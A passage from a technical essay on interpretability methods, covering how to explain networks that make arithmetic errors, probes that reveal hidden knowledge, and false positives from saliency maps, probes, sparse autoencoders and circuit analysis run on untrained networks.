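Grouping inputs this way has its own selection problem. Inputs are put in a group because they match a candidate algorithm, so a high IIA within the group is partly a result of the selection, and a longer list of candidates gives more chances of an accidental match. The IIA requirement also applies only to interventions between inputs in the same group. If two groups of equal size cover all the inputs, half of the possible pairs are never tested. The grouping is more convincing if it follows a rule that someone can state in advance. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their definition with such a rule, in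 which the network adds in a different order depending on the size of the first number. A researcher could check a rule like that on inputs not used to form the groups.

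## Interpret a network that gets the task wrong

An interpretation of a failing network needs to predict the network's outputs, including the wrong ones. Reporting that a network adds badly isn't enough, because we can't work out from that what it will output for 27 + 35.

### An adder that drops the carry

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers one column at a time and never carries. For 27 + 35, the units digits add up to 12, and the network keeps only the 2. The tens digits add up to 5, so it outputs 52 instead of 62. The network writes the tens total in full, so it correctly answers 137 for 64 + 73.

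Whether the network is right depends only on the two unit digits. Of the 100 possible pairs, 55 add up to 9 or less and need no carry, so the network's accuracy is 55%. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, it gets 4,455 right and 3,645 wrong. The rule "add each column and drop the carry" predicts all 8,100 outputs, so it describes the network even if philosophers disagree about whether this is miscomputation.

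If T(x) is the correct output for input x, N(x) the network's output and A(x) the output that the interpretation predicts, the share of errors it predicts is

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs with } N(x) \neq T(x) \text{ and } A(x) = N(x)}{\text{number of inputs with } N(x) \neq T(x)}$$

The rule that drops the carry scores 100%, while ordinary addition scores zero because it never gives a wrong answer. Keeping only the sums the network gets right would hide this difference.

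A perfect score still doesn't establish the network's internal steps. Another network could give the same outputs by computing 62, setting a flag because the units came to more than 9, and then subtracting ten. If a researcher copied in the flag from 21 + 34, where the units come to 5, this second network would answer 62. The network that drops the carry has no such flag, although a flexible enough alignment map might imitate one.

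### Why language models make mistakes in addition

Earlier research on arithmetic in language models focused on correct answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit using only prompts that the model completed correctly. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, several such neurons together favour 158.

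They then compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the prompts it got wrong had more of these neurons associated with them, although they had thought those prompts might have too few. But the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less strongly on those prompts. This helps explain why the model doesn't choose the correct answer, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the model gives. To predict that, one would have to add up the neurons' support for every candidate answer and check whether the model's actual answer had the most.

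#### Looking one column ahead

Later studies started from the errors. Language models write the leftmost digit of a sum first, but that digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 rather than 3 because the units column carries a one, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and makes it carry too. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. The model carries if the digits in the next column add up to 10 or more, and doesn't if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the column after that, which the model has not considered, so it guesses.

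Baeumel and colleagues tested this on sets of 100 problems, each with a different pattern of carries. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had trouble with the first digit of the answer when the tens digits added to 9, as in 246 + 155 and 256 + 142, and did well otherwise. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at a time, had the same trouble on six-digit numbers where the carry started two columns away. The heuristic also predicted fairly well how accuracy on the first digit would fall as the models added more numbers, although the models did somewhat worse than predicted with eight or more.

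The match with overall accuracy when adding two numbers is less convincing. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to Gemma's 97.1% without an example in the prompt. But they treat the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so guessing on those pairs should give an overall accuracy of about 95%. If all of Gemma's errors were in these cases, it got about 29% of them wrong, while guessing would get about half wrong.

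#### A noisy estimate of the carry

A more graded account could explain why the model does better than guessing. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They call the exact value the carry potential, Φ. It is the total of the next column divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. For the first digit of 147 + 255,

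$$\Phi = \frac{4+5}{10} + \frac{7+5}{100} = 1.02$$

so the correct carry is 1. Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate differs from Φ by random noise with standard deviation σ. The estimate can then fall below 1, in which case the model drops the carry. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the probability of an error is

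$$Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. Off-by-one errors were most common when Φ was close to a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two whole numbers. The formula fitted the error rates well, with an R² of 0.80 and σ of about 0.05.

With that value of σ, the noise formula predicts an error on 147 + 255 about a third of the time and almost never on 147 + 293, where Φ is 1.40. Its prediction differs from that of Baeumel and colleagues' heuristic for 150 + 240. The heuristic predicts an even chance of error because the tens digits add up to 9, while the noise formula gives only about 2% because Φ is 0.90. These percentages are only illustrative, since the value of σ comes from a different model and longer sums, but experimenters could easily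 test which prediction is closer.

A network with fixed weights gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same input, so much of this "noise" stands for influences that the formula leaves out. The account therefore predicts how often certain errors occur, but not exactly which sums will go wrong. *Close enough?* (2026) examines whether the same account also fits multiplication errors in several small language models.

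#### Errors in larger models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) classified addition errors in larger models, including some leading systems in 2025. They gave each model 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Some errors came from carrying when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. In others, the model seemed to have shifted one number by a few places before adding. Together, these two types made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

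Some of these matches could be coincidence. Bie and colleagues count an error as a shift if its first six digits match the sum after moving one number by up to ten places. They calculate that a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. Carrying errors are easier to match by chance. If a model wrote a digit off by one at a random place, the next column would have the required total roughly one time in ten, which is still far too rare to explain most of the carrying errors.

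Bie and colleagues also found that GPT-5, whose errors were mostly shifts, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. This is probably because the model receives digits in groups of three, and a leftover group makes the digits harder to line up. These results describe only the models' behaviour, so they can guide a search for internal mechanisms but don't identify one.

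### Information that does not reach the answer

A network can give a wrong answer while its activations still contain information about the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B with sums of two three-digit numbers. They used 800 problems, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes on the model's activations. In the later layers, some probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy. Others predicted the first digit of the correct answer with over 90% accuracy, whereas a probe that just read the model's answer would have been right only half of the time.

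The probe might have done the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where separate probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. They reasoned that a probe that could add should also find the correct answer there, but probes found it only in much later layers. They concluded that the later layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probe refines. The check doesn't completely rule out addition by the probe, because later layers may store the same digits in a form that is easier to add.

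This can easily happen with the imaginary adder. If one of its layers stores the two unit digits as ordinary numbers, a linear probe can add them and check whether the total is more than 9. The probe will detect carries perfectly, even though the network never computes them.

#### Hidden knowledge of facts

Facts are a better test in one respect, because a probe cannot derive from a question who wrote a particular book. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three language models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected about 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

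They compared scores based on the model's output with scores from a linear probe. The output score was either the probability of the answer or the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked. The probe was trained on other questions and scored each candidate answer from the model's activations for the question and that answer. When Gemma-2-9B was asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, apparently because BMW has an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The correct candidate scored higher in three pairs when scored by its probability, in five when the model was asked whether it was true, and in all eight when scored by the probe.

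On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score based on outputs, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. This gain was small partly because the correct answer was often missing from the samples.

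*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) similarly reports that probes for the correct option were more accurate than the models. Other probes predicted the option the model would choose, often with over 90% accuracy.

#### Does the model know more than its answers show?

A probe may pick up clues that have little to do with knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, in the usual setting where models write their own answers, a simple baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the activations. It also found that rough methods of labelling answers as correct could make a signal appear where there was none. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the risk from labelling by using a language model to judge the answers and having people check its judgements. But their candidate answers also differed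 in wording, so a baseline using only the text would be a useful comparison.

The paper then tested for hidden information with a task in which the proposed answers alone gave no clue to whether they were correct. An ant follows a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge a proposed final position. A control that saw only the proposed position scored 0.500, which is chance. On short paths, a score based on the model's output reached 0.59 and the probe reached 0.70, so the activations contained some information that the output didn't show. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.54 and 0.58, and the paper reports essentially no hidden information.

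A probe may also pick up how hard a question is rather than what the model knows. If a question is about an obscure author, many models will get it wrong, and a probe may learn to recognise obscure names. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by trying to predict one model's correctness from another model's activations. If that works as well as using the model's own activations, the information probably comes from the question. This objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues' rankings, because each ranking compares candidate answers to the same question.

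*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) adds that some wrong answers come from associations the model has learned, much as correct answers do. The internal processes then look alike, so a probe may be unable to distinguish these wrong answers from correct ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test that needs no probe. The experimenter gives the model the first part of the correct answer and lets it finish, then does the same with equally likely beginnings of wrong answers as a control.

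These checks can strengthen the case that the information is present, but they don't show whether the network uses it. A network may use the information and still answer wrongly if other signals outweigh it. This would fit the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied, which still promote the correct answer on prompts the model gets wrong, but less strongly.

### Structure that forms before success

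A network can also build part of a mechanism before it can solve the task. The best-known example is grokking, or delayed generalisation, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied this in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They proposed that the networks represent numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation. This mechanism developed gradually while the networks were still failing on new sums, and accuracy rose sharply only later.

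While such a network is still failing, its memorised answers may predict its outputs better than the rotation does. So the claim that it contains a mechanism for addition is about one part of the network, not its overall behaviour. A researcher can test the claim by isolating that part and checking whether it gives correct answers to new sums.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how models develop during training, not just the finished model. Among the studies they describe, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads, components that help a model continue repeated patterns, form abruptly early in training. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that internal syntactic structure helps a model learn grammatical rules.

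Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that a smooth average learning curve can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which become visible only when researchers separate the examples by type. A mechanism that seems to appear before the network succeeds may therefore already be producing correct answers on some kinds of input. Researchers need to check accuracy on those inputs before concluding that the mechanism came first.

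Nikankin and colleagues also studied training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. The neurons from the finished model appeared gradually, and those already present in earlier snapshots accounted on average for 79% of what the heuristics contributed at that point. But the earliest snapshot, from step 23,000 of 143,000, was the first in which the model did arithmetic well. The study therefore shows how the mechanism developed after the model had become fairly competent, but not what existed before.

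Someone who already knows what the finished network does can easily find early signs of a mechanism. The measurement must be able to show that the mechanism is absent. The most flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues could not do this even at the start of training. A stronger test is to use the early structure to predict which training runs will learn the task, and when. Biderman and colleagues stress this kind of prediction. They also cite evidence that random differences between runs can lead to different behaviour and internal mechanisms, so the test requires several runs.

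### Can an odd enough algorithm fit any failure?

One objection to interpreting failing networks is that a researcher can always invent an algorithm to match the errors. For example, they could say that the imaginary adder uses ordinary addition except for 27 + 35, where it outputs 52, and list every other mistake as a further exception. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that the relationship between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many, so even a less artificial algorithm may be only one of several that fit the network.

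Testing the account on errors that played no part in its construction deals with the list of exceptions. Suppose the researcher has seen 1,000 of the 8,100 sums, including about 450 errors:

| Account | Correct outputs predicted, out of 4,455 | Wrong outputs predicted, out of 3,645 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 4,455 | 0 |
| Ordinary addition with a list of the errors seen | 4,455 | About 450 |
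| Add each column and drop the carry | 4,455 | 3,645 |

The rule that drops the carry predicts all the errors in the remaining 7,100 sums, even if the researcher thought of it after seeing only a few errors, while the list predicts none of them. Real errors are less regular, so it helps to compare the account with chance, as Bie and colleagues did for shifted numbers.

New errors can't rule out an exact copy of the network, which would predict every mistake, so simplicity matters too. Biderman and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, take simplicity to mean relying on as few independent assumptions as possible. Bie and colleagues' model of carrying errors does well by this standard, since it needs only one number, the probability p that the model gets a difficult carry wrong. If a sum has n such carries and nothing else goes wrong, the probability of a correct answer is

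$$(1-p)^n$$

With p at 2% and ten difficult carries, the formula gives about 82%. Bie and colleagues found that the errors were largely consistent with it.

But the simplest explanation isn't always the most faithful. Nikankin and colleagues' explanation involves thousands of neurons and many overlapping patterns, and it may be complicated because the model is. They also admit that they chose the types of pattern themselves, so those types may reflect what people find easy to recognise.

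Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. If the adder's only fault is the missing carry, adding one to its tens total should change 52 to 62. The same intervention on 21 + 34 should change the correct answer, 55, to 65. Predicting both results is a harder test of an interpretation than predicting only the correction.

Wen and colleagues tried to correct Qwen3-4B's errors using two probes, one that estimated the total of the current column and another that estimated the carry potential. If the digit the model was about to write did not fit these estimates, they replaced it with one that did. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.26% to 89.56%. However, replacing digits using a probe trained directly on the correct answers raised it to 89.13%, so most of the improvement does not depend on their account of carrying.

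A further experiment gives better evidence about where the errors arise. When Wen and colleagues used both probes and allowed no margin for uncertainty in the carry, accuracy was 86.7%. Supplying the true column total raised it to 90.5%, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%, which suggests that the carry is the main problem. But because the researchers supplied the true carry themselves, the result does not show that the model had computed it.

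They also moved the model's activations along a line between the average for a correct 4 with a carry of 1 and the average for a correct 5 with a carry of 2. When the model was already near the boundary, smaller changes altered its answer, as the account predicts. But these averages differ in the digit as well as the carry, and the intervention was in the final layer, so it may simply have made the model more likely to write "5". Changing the carry in an earlier layer while holding the column total fixed would be a clearer test.

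## Run the method on an untrained network: what has been found

An untrained network has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method identifies in it is a false positive. When a trained network fails its task, it can be hard to tell whether an interpretation fits it only by accident, because the network may still have learned something from its training data.

The dead salmon study of 2009 applied this idea to brain scans. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the standard analysis tested each one separately for a response to the pictures. If someone runs 1,000 tests on noise with a 5% false positive rate, about 50 will come out positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the salmon's apparent response to the analysis's failure to correct for the number of tests.

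The paper reproduces the mistake in BERT with random weights. For each layer, it finds the main directions in which the activations vary and correlates each one with whether a film review is positive or negative. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons and says these weak correlations would probably not remain significant with it.

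This is the easy case, because a standard correction for the number of tests removes the false positives. In the harder case, a method scores far above chance on a trained network and about as well on a random one. The correction doesn't help here, and only the comparison with the random network reveals the problem.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, starting with the output layer and randomizing one more layer at each step, and compared each new map with the original.

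If a saliency map shows what the network learned, it should become unrecognisable when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. Plain gradient maps changed a lot, but guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, still outlined the object.

Some methods make this almost inevitable because they multiply the gradient by the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list a known result that one version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in certain simple networks. Consider what that does to an image of four pixels, two black and two bright:

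| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Gradient, random network | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.72 | 1.1 |

Both maps are blank on the black pixels and highlight the bright ones. Nearly any gradient would produce this pattern, so someone looking at the second map would still see the bright object.

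#### Recent repetitions of the test

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the test on newer networks. After the researchers randomised every layer of a vision transformer, maps from a standard form of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps, ignoring the sign. This was the highest correlation of any method they tried. On an older network, VGG-16, another form of LRP had a correlation of 0.341.

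For context, Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which different methods' explanations of the same predictions had a median rank correlation below 0.5. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but randomising a whole network may change an LRP map little more than switching to another method.

*Playing the Network Backward* also measures the calculation behind the map. It treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over routes from the output to the input, and compares two distributions P and Q by their Hellinger distance:

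$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\text{routes } r} \sqrt{P(r)\,Q(r)}}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no route in common. Suppose two routes lead to the same pixel. The trained network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the randomised network gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The distance is about 0.63, but the map is the same, because all the importance ends up on that pixel either way.

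The experiment showed something similar. The distance rose as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer and stayed near the value for a completely random model, even where the maps kept some of their structure. The backward calculation therefore did depend on the learned weights, but turning the result into a picture lost that information. This is little help to someone who sees only the picture, and the researchers accept that the maps fail the test.

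Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, report results that look more reassuring. They randomised ten randomly chosen layers in each of several image classifiers, left the rest unchanged, and measured the change in the maps as one minus the absolute correlation between the old map and the new one. For five explanation methods, the change was between 0.53 and 0.93 in most networks, and between 0.90 and almost 1 in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

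But a large change doesn't show that the original map was informative. Gradient maps for the ResNet-50 with ImageNet training changed by 0.998, which is nearly the maximum. Yet when the researchers compared the original maps with outlines of the cats and dogs in the pictures, only 37% of the highest-ranked pixels fell on the animal. A random map would have scored almost as well, because the animal covered about 30% of the average picture. Random noise would also pass the randomisation test, because a second sample of noise is uncorrelated with the first.

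#### How much the test can show

Alexander Binder and colleagues made a similar criticism of this test in a 2023 paper. They showed that uninformative maps can easily pass it. They also argued that we shouldn't expect maps to change completely when random layers sit on top of trained ones, because neurons that are strongly active in the lower layers are likely to contribute strongly to the output whatever the weights above them are.

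They also pointed out that the test ranks methods differently from tests of how well a map predicts the network's behaviour. The newer results on the vision transformer fit this. The LRP maps that kept the most structure did better than plain gradients when researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels first and tracked the network's output. The average scores were 6.97 for LRP and 8.08 for gradients, where a lower score means the output fell faster.

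A method that fails the test can therefore still tell us something about a trained network. But a random network can produce the same outline of an object, so the outline alone is no evidence that the trained network has learned to recognise the object.

### Probes

A probe learns its own weights from labelled examples, so it can supply part of the answer itself. In 2018, Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained probes to read simple linguistic properties, such as sentence length, from models that turn sentences into lists of numbers. They included models with random weights for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work as one of the studies in which probes recovered information from random representations with high accuracy.

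It isn't hard to see how this can happen. Suppose an untrained network gives each word w a random vector v_w and represents a sentence of n words by the average of their vectors, h. A linear probe with weights u then computes

$$u \cdot h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w} u \cdot v_w$$

Each word contributes its own score, u · v_w. Training the probe can lower the score of "awful" and raise the score of "wonderful", which turns the probe into a simple word-counting classifier. The random vectors only have to differ enough for the probe to tell the words apart. BERT's random layers also mix the words of a sentence, but evidently enough information about them survives for the probe to work.

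#### Trained and random BERT compared

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 copies given new random weights, to find out how much training adds. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. The difference grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown it to be statistically significant.

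In a second experiment, a probe predicted the part of speech, such as noun or verb, of each word in 500 sentences. This time the trained model's middle layers gave better results than the random copies, but by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common label. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can get most of the labels right from that alone.

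In an experiment on geography, the trained Pythia-160M did better than partly randomised controls. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. The controls kept the trained word vectors, called embeddings, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly but consistently better than the random ones, with a gap of about 25 standard deviations by the final layers. The trained layers had therefore learned something about location, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

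#### Testing the probe with random labels

John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed a control that tests the probe instead of the network. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "of" always 3. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary labels. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests it could have memorised most of the parts of speech too.

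Testing a probe on random labels and testing it on random networks can lead to different conclusions. The controls in the geography experiment combined trained embeddings with random layers. Trained embeddings tend to place nouns near other nouns, so a simple probe might read parts of speech from those networks much more easily than arbitrary labels. Its selectivity would be high even though the layers had learned nothing. The researcher would have to compare trained layers with random ones to discover that.

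### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns from the activations it is meant to explain, but it does so without labels. It turns an activation vector h into a list of features f and then tries to rebuild h from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_d f$$

Training reduces the difference between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the size of the features:

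$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most features to zero, so each input activates only a few. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to say what those texts have in common.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Features from random transformers were about as easy to describe as features from trained ones, and other common measures of SAE quality were also similar. The results held across several model sizes and different layers.

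The text may account for much of this. In an untrained transformer, every occurrence of "Paris" starts from the same random vector, which each layer then changes in a fixed way depending on the context. An SAE can reduce its error by giving that vector its own feature. Because this feature is active on "Paris" and almost nowhere else, "the word Paris" is an easy and very accurate description of it, but the description doesn't reflect anything the network has learned.

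The best reply is that an average score hides differences between features. A feature for one word and a feature for sarcasm can both score highly if their descriptions are accurate, so a trained and a random network could have the same average even if their features are very different in kind. The result of Heap and colleagues therefore shows that a high score for ease of description cannot establish that the model learned the feature, but it doesn't show that every feature in a trained model is an artefact. A stronger argument would start from features that the random model lacks, such as one that responds to the same idea in different words.

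Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, give another reason for caution about how researchers evaluate SAEs. They built a dictionary of 16,000 concepts for Gemma 3 4B using only its output matrix, the table of learned numbers that turns the last activations into a score for each word. They did this without training anything or running any text through the model. They then compared their dictionary with a published SAE of about the same size on four text classification tasks, including sorting news stories by topic.

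The classifier, when limited to one feature, was 89.1% accurate with the SAE and 83.7% accurate with the dictionary. With 50 features, the figures were 94.4% and 94.6%. The SAE did keep a lead in the same comparison at an early layer.

The output matrix comes from a trained model, so the dictionary isn't a false positive. But sorting news stories seems to require little more than knowing which words go together. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a mechanism in the layer it analyses.

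### A method that finds almost nothing in untrained models

Nalagatla and colleagues also ran their own method on untrained language models and got very different results from those for SAEs. Their method has no trained component. They pass each word through the model by itself and record only whether each number in its activations is positive or negative.

To look for a concept such as animals, they start with a list of about 50 animal words. For each position in the activations, they work out how often the number is positive for the listed words (p₁) and for the other words in the vocabulary (p₂), and calculate

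$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + |p_1 - p_2|}{2}$$

If the number at a position is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words, that position scores 0.8. A score of 0.5 means the number's sign does not distinguish the concept at all. A concept counts as discoverable if at least one position scores 0.75 or higher.

They tried 175 concepts, including emotions, professions and parts of computer code. All 175 were discoverable in the trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3 4B. Mistral 7B's smaller vocabulary had no suitable words for four of the concepts, and 168 of the remaining 171 were discoverable. They then gave the same models random weights. They also ran a version of the method that uses no list of concepts, but starts from 200 single words and looks for groups with similar signs.

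| Model | Score, trained | Score, untrained | Concepts found in untrained model | Groups found from 200 starting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 | 1 |

The one group in Mistral included the words "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which share no obvious meaning. Its pattern also matched 3.4% of the vocabulary. A person looking at the group would probably reject it.

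#### Why this can be consistent with the SAE results

The results for signs and for SAEs are compatible because the two methods measure different things. An SAE feature can count as a success even if it detects only the word "Paris". Nalagatla and colleagues test whether dozens of words with related meanings share a sign. If the embeddings are random, "cat" and "dog" start from unrelated vectors, so there is no reason to expect them to share a sign. An untrained transformer can therefore have many features for single words and hardly any for concepts.

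An SAE also has more freedom to find a pattern, because it can combine all the numbers in the activations in whatever way reduces its error, while the sign method has to use each number as it is. A fairer comparison would run both methods on the same random models and look for the same concepts, but Nalagatla and colleagues did not do this. They also used only one set of random weights for each model.

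To explain the 11 concepts in untrained Mistral, Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that words with similar embeddings stay similar when they pass through random layers, and that the effect is stronger in Mistral because its vocabulary is smaller. But this requires related words to start with similar embeddings, which they won't if the embeddings are random too.

The method may also repeat the mistake in the salmon study, because it picks the best of the 4,096 numbers in Mistral's activations. If a concept had only ten words in the vocabulary, we would expect about four of those numbers to be positive for all ten words by chance (4,096 divided by 2¹⁰). A number that is also positive for half of the other words scores exactly 0.75, so the concept counts as discoverable. With 50 words, this would almost never happen, so it would help to know how many words each of the 11 concepts had.

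#### Which part of the model has to be trained

The method found almost no concepts in untrained models, which is good evidence that the concepts come from training. But this doesn't show that the layers learned them, because in the trained models the same method found all 175 concepts in the embeddings of Qwen and Gemma, and 163 of 171 in Mistral's, before the first layer.

A model with trained embeddings and random layers might therefore still have many of the concepts. The geography experiment used such a model as its control, and the random layers kept most of the information about location. For claims about what a layer computes, this control is a harder test than randomising the whole model.

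### Circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour. A common test is to switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same, but several circuits can pass for the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Switching a component off sets it to 0, so A alone passes the test, and so does B alone.

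| Components left on | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Same as the full network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A and B are equally small and do the same job, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which circuit is right. Further interventions rule out both single-component circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both components.

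In a network this small, the interventions to try are obvious. Large networks may have many backup routes that matter only on some inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose them. In language models, for example, when researchers remove one component, others sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes and the removed component looks unimportant.

In a 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues studied networks that compute logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. Many explanations passed the usual tests but were incompatible with one another, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that this was also true of random networks. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has a related problem because flexible alignment maps can match an algorithm to an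 untrained network.

An explanation of an untrained network can still be true. Any network with two true-or-false inputs and one true-or-false output, trained or not, computes one of 16 possible functions. Suppose a neuron outputs "true" when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than 1, and its random weights are 0.6 and 0.7. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the sum is 1.3 if both inputs are true and at most 0.7 otherwise, so the neuron computes "and". That description is correct, although it would be wrong to add that the neuron learned the function.

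If many incompatible circuits in a network pass the test, a researcher can't claim that one of them is the only explanation, though its components may still produce the output.

### What an untrained network already contains

A network with random weights still has a lot of information about its input, because different inputs usually give different activations, as we saw with the equality network. Random layers also tend to preserve how similar two inputs are, which makes much of that information easy to read.

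Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a random table of weights W with m rows. The weights are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/m. For two inputs x and y, the average result over many random tables is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Wx)\cdot(Wy)\big] = x \cdot y$$

This is because the product of two different weights in the same row averages zero, while the square of each weight averages 1/m, and there are m rows to add up. For any one table of weights the match is only approximate, but it improves as the layer gets wider. Suppose x and y have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8. After a layer with 768 outputs, like BERT's, and normally distributed weights, their dot product will typically be within about 0.05 of that.

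A simple probe that works on the input will therefore often work nearly as well after a random layer. Non-linear functions distort the similarities somewhat, and the distortion can build up from layer to layer. This may be why the readable information about location fell from 45% to 38% in the random layers of Pythia-160M.

Architecture adds more structure. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

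$$h_{\text{next}} = h + F(h)$$

Even if F is random, the original h is still part of the sum, so information about the current word passes through the whole network. In image networks, convolutional layers compare neighbouring pixels and use the same weights everywhere in the picture, so even with random weights they often respond more strongly at the edge of an object than on a plain background.

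Architecture can also produce patterns that look like the result of training. Nalagatla and colleagues plotted every number in a model's activations from layer to layer, for twenty different prompts at once. They saw a banded, diamond-shaped lattice that widened with depth and looked the same for every prompt. It also appeared in language, vision and audio models with random weights, so training could not have created it, though training did make it less symmetrical and less even. No individual number followed the lattice, which appeared only when the researchers overlaid thousands of numbers.

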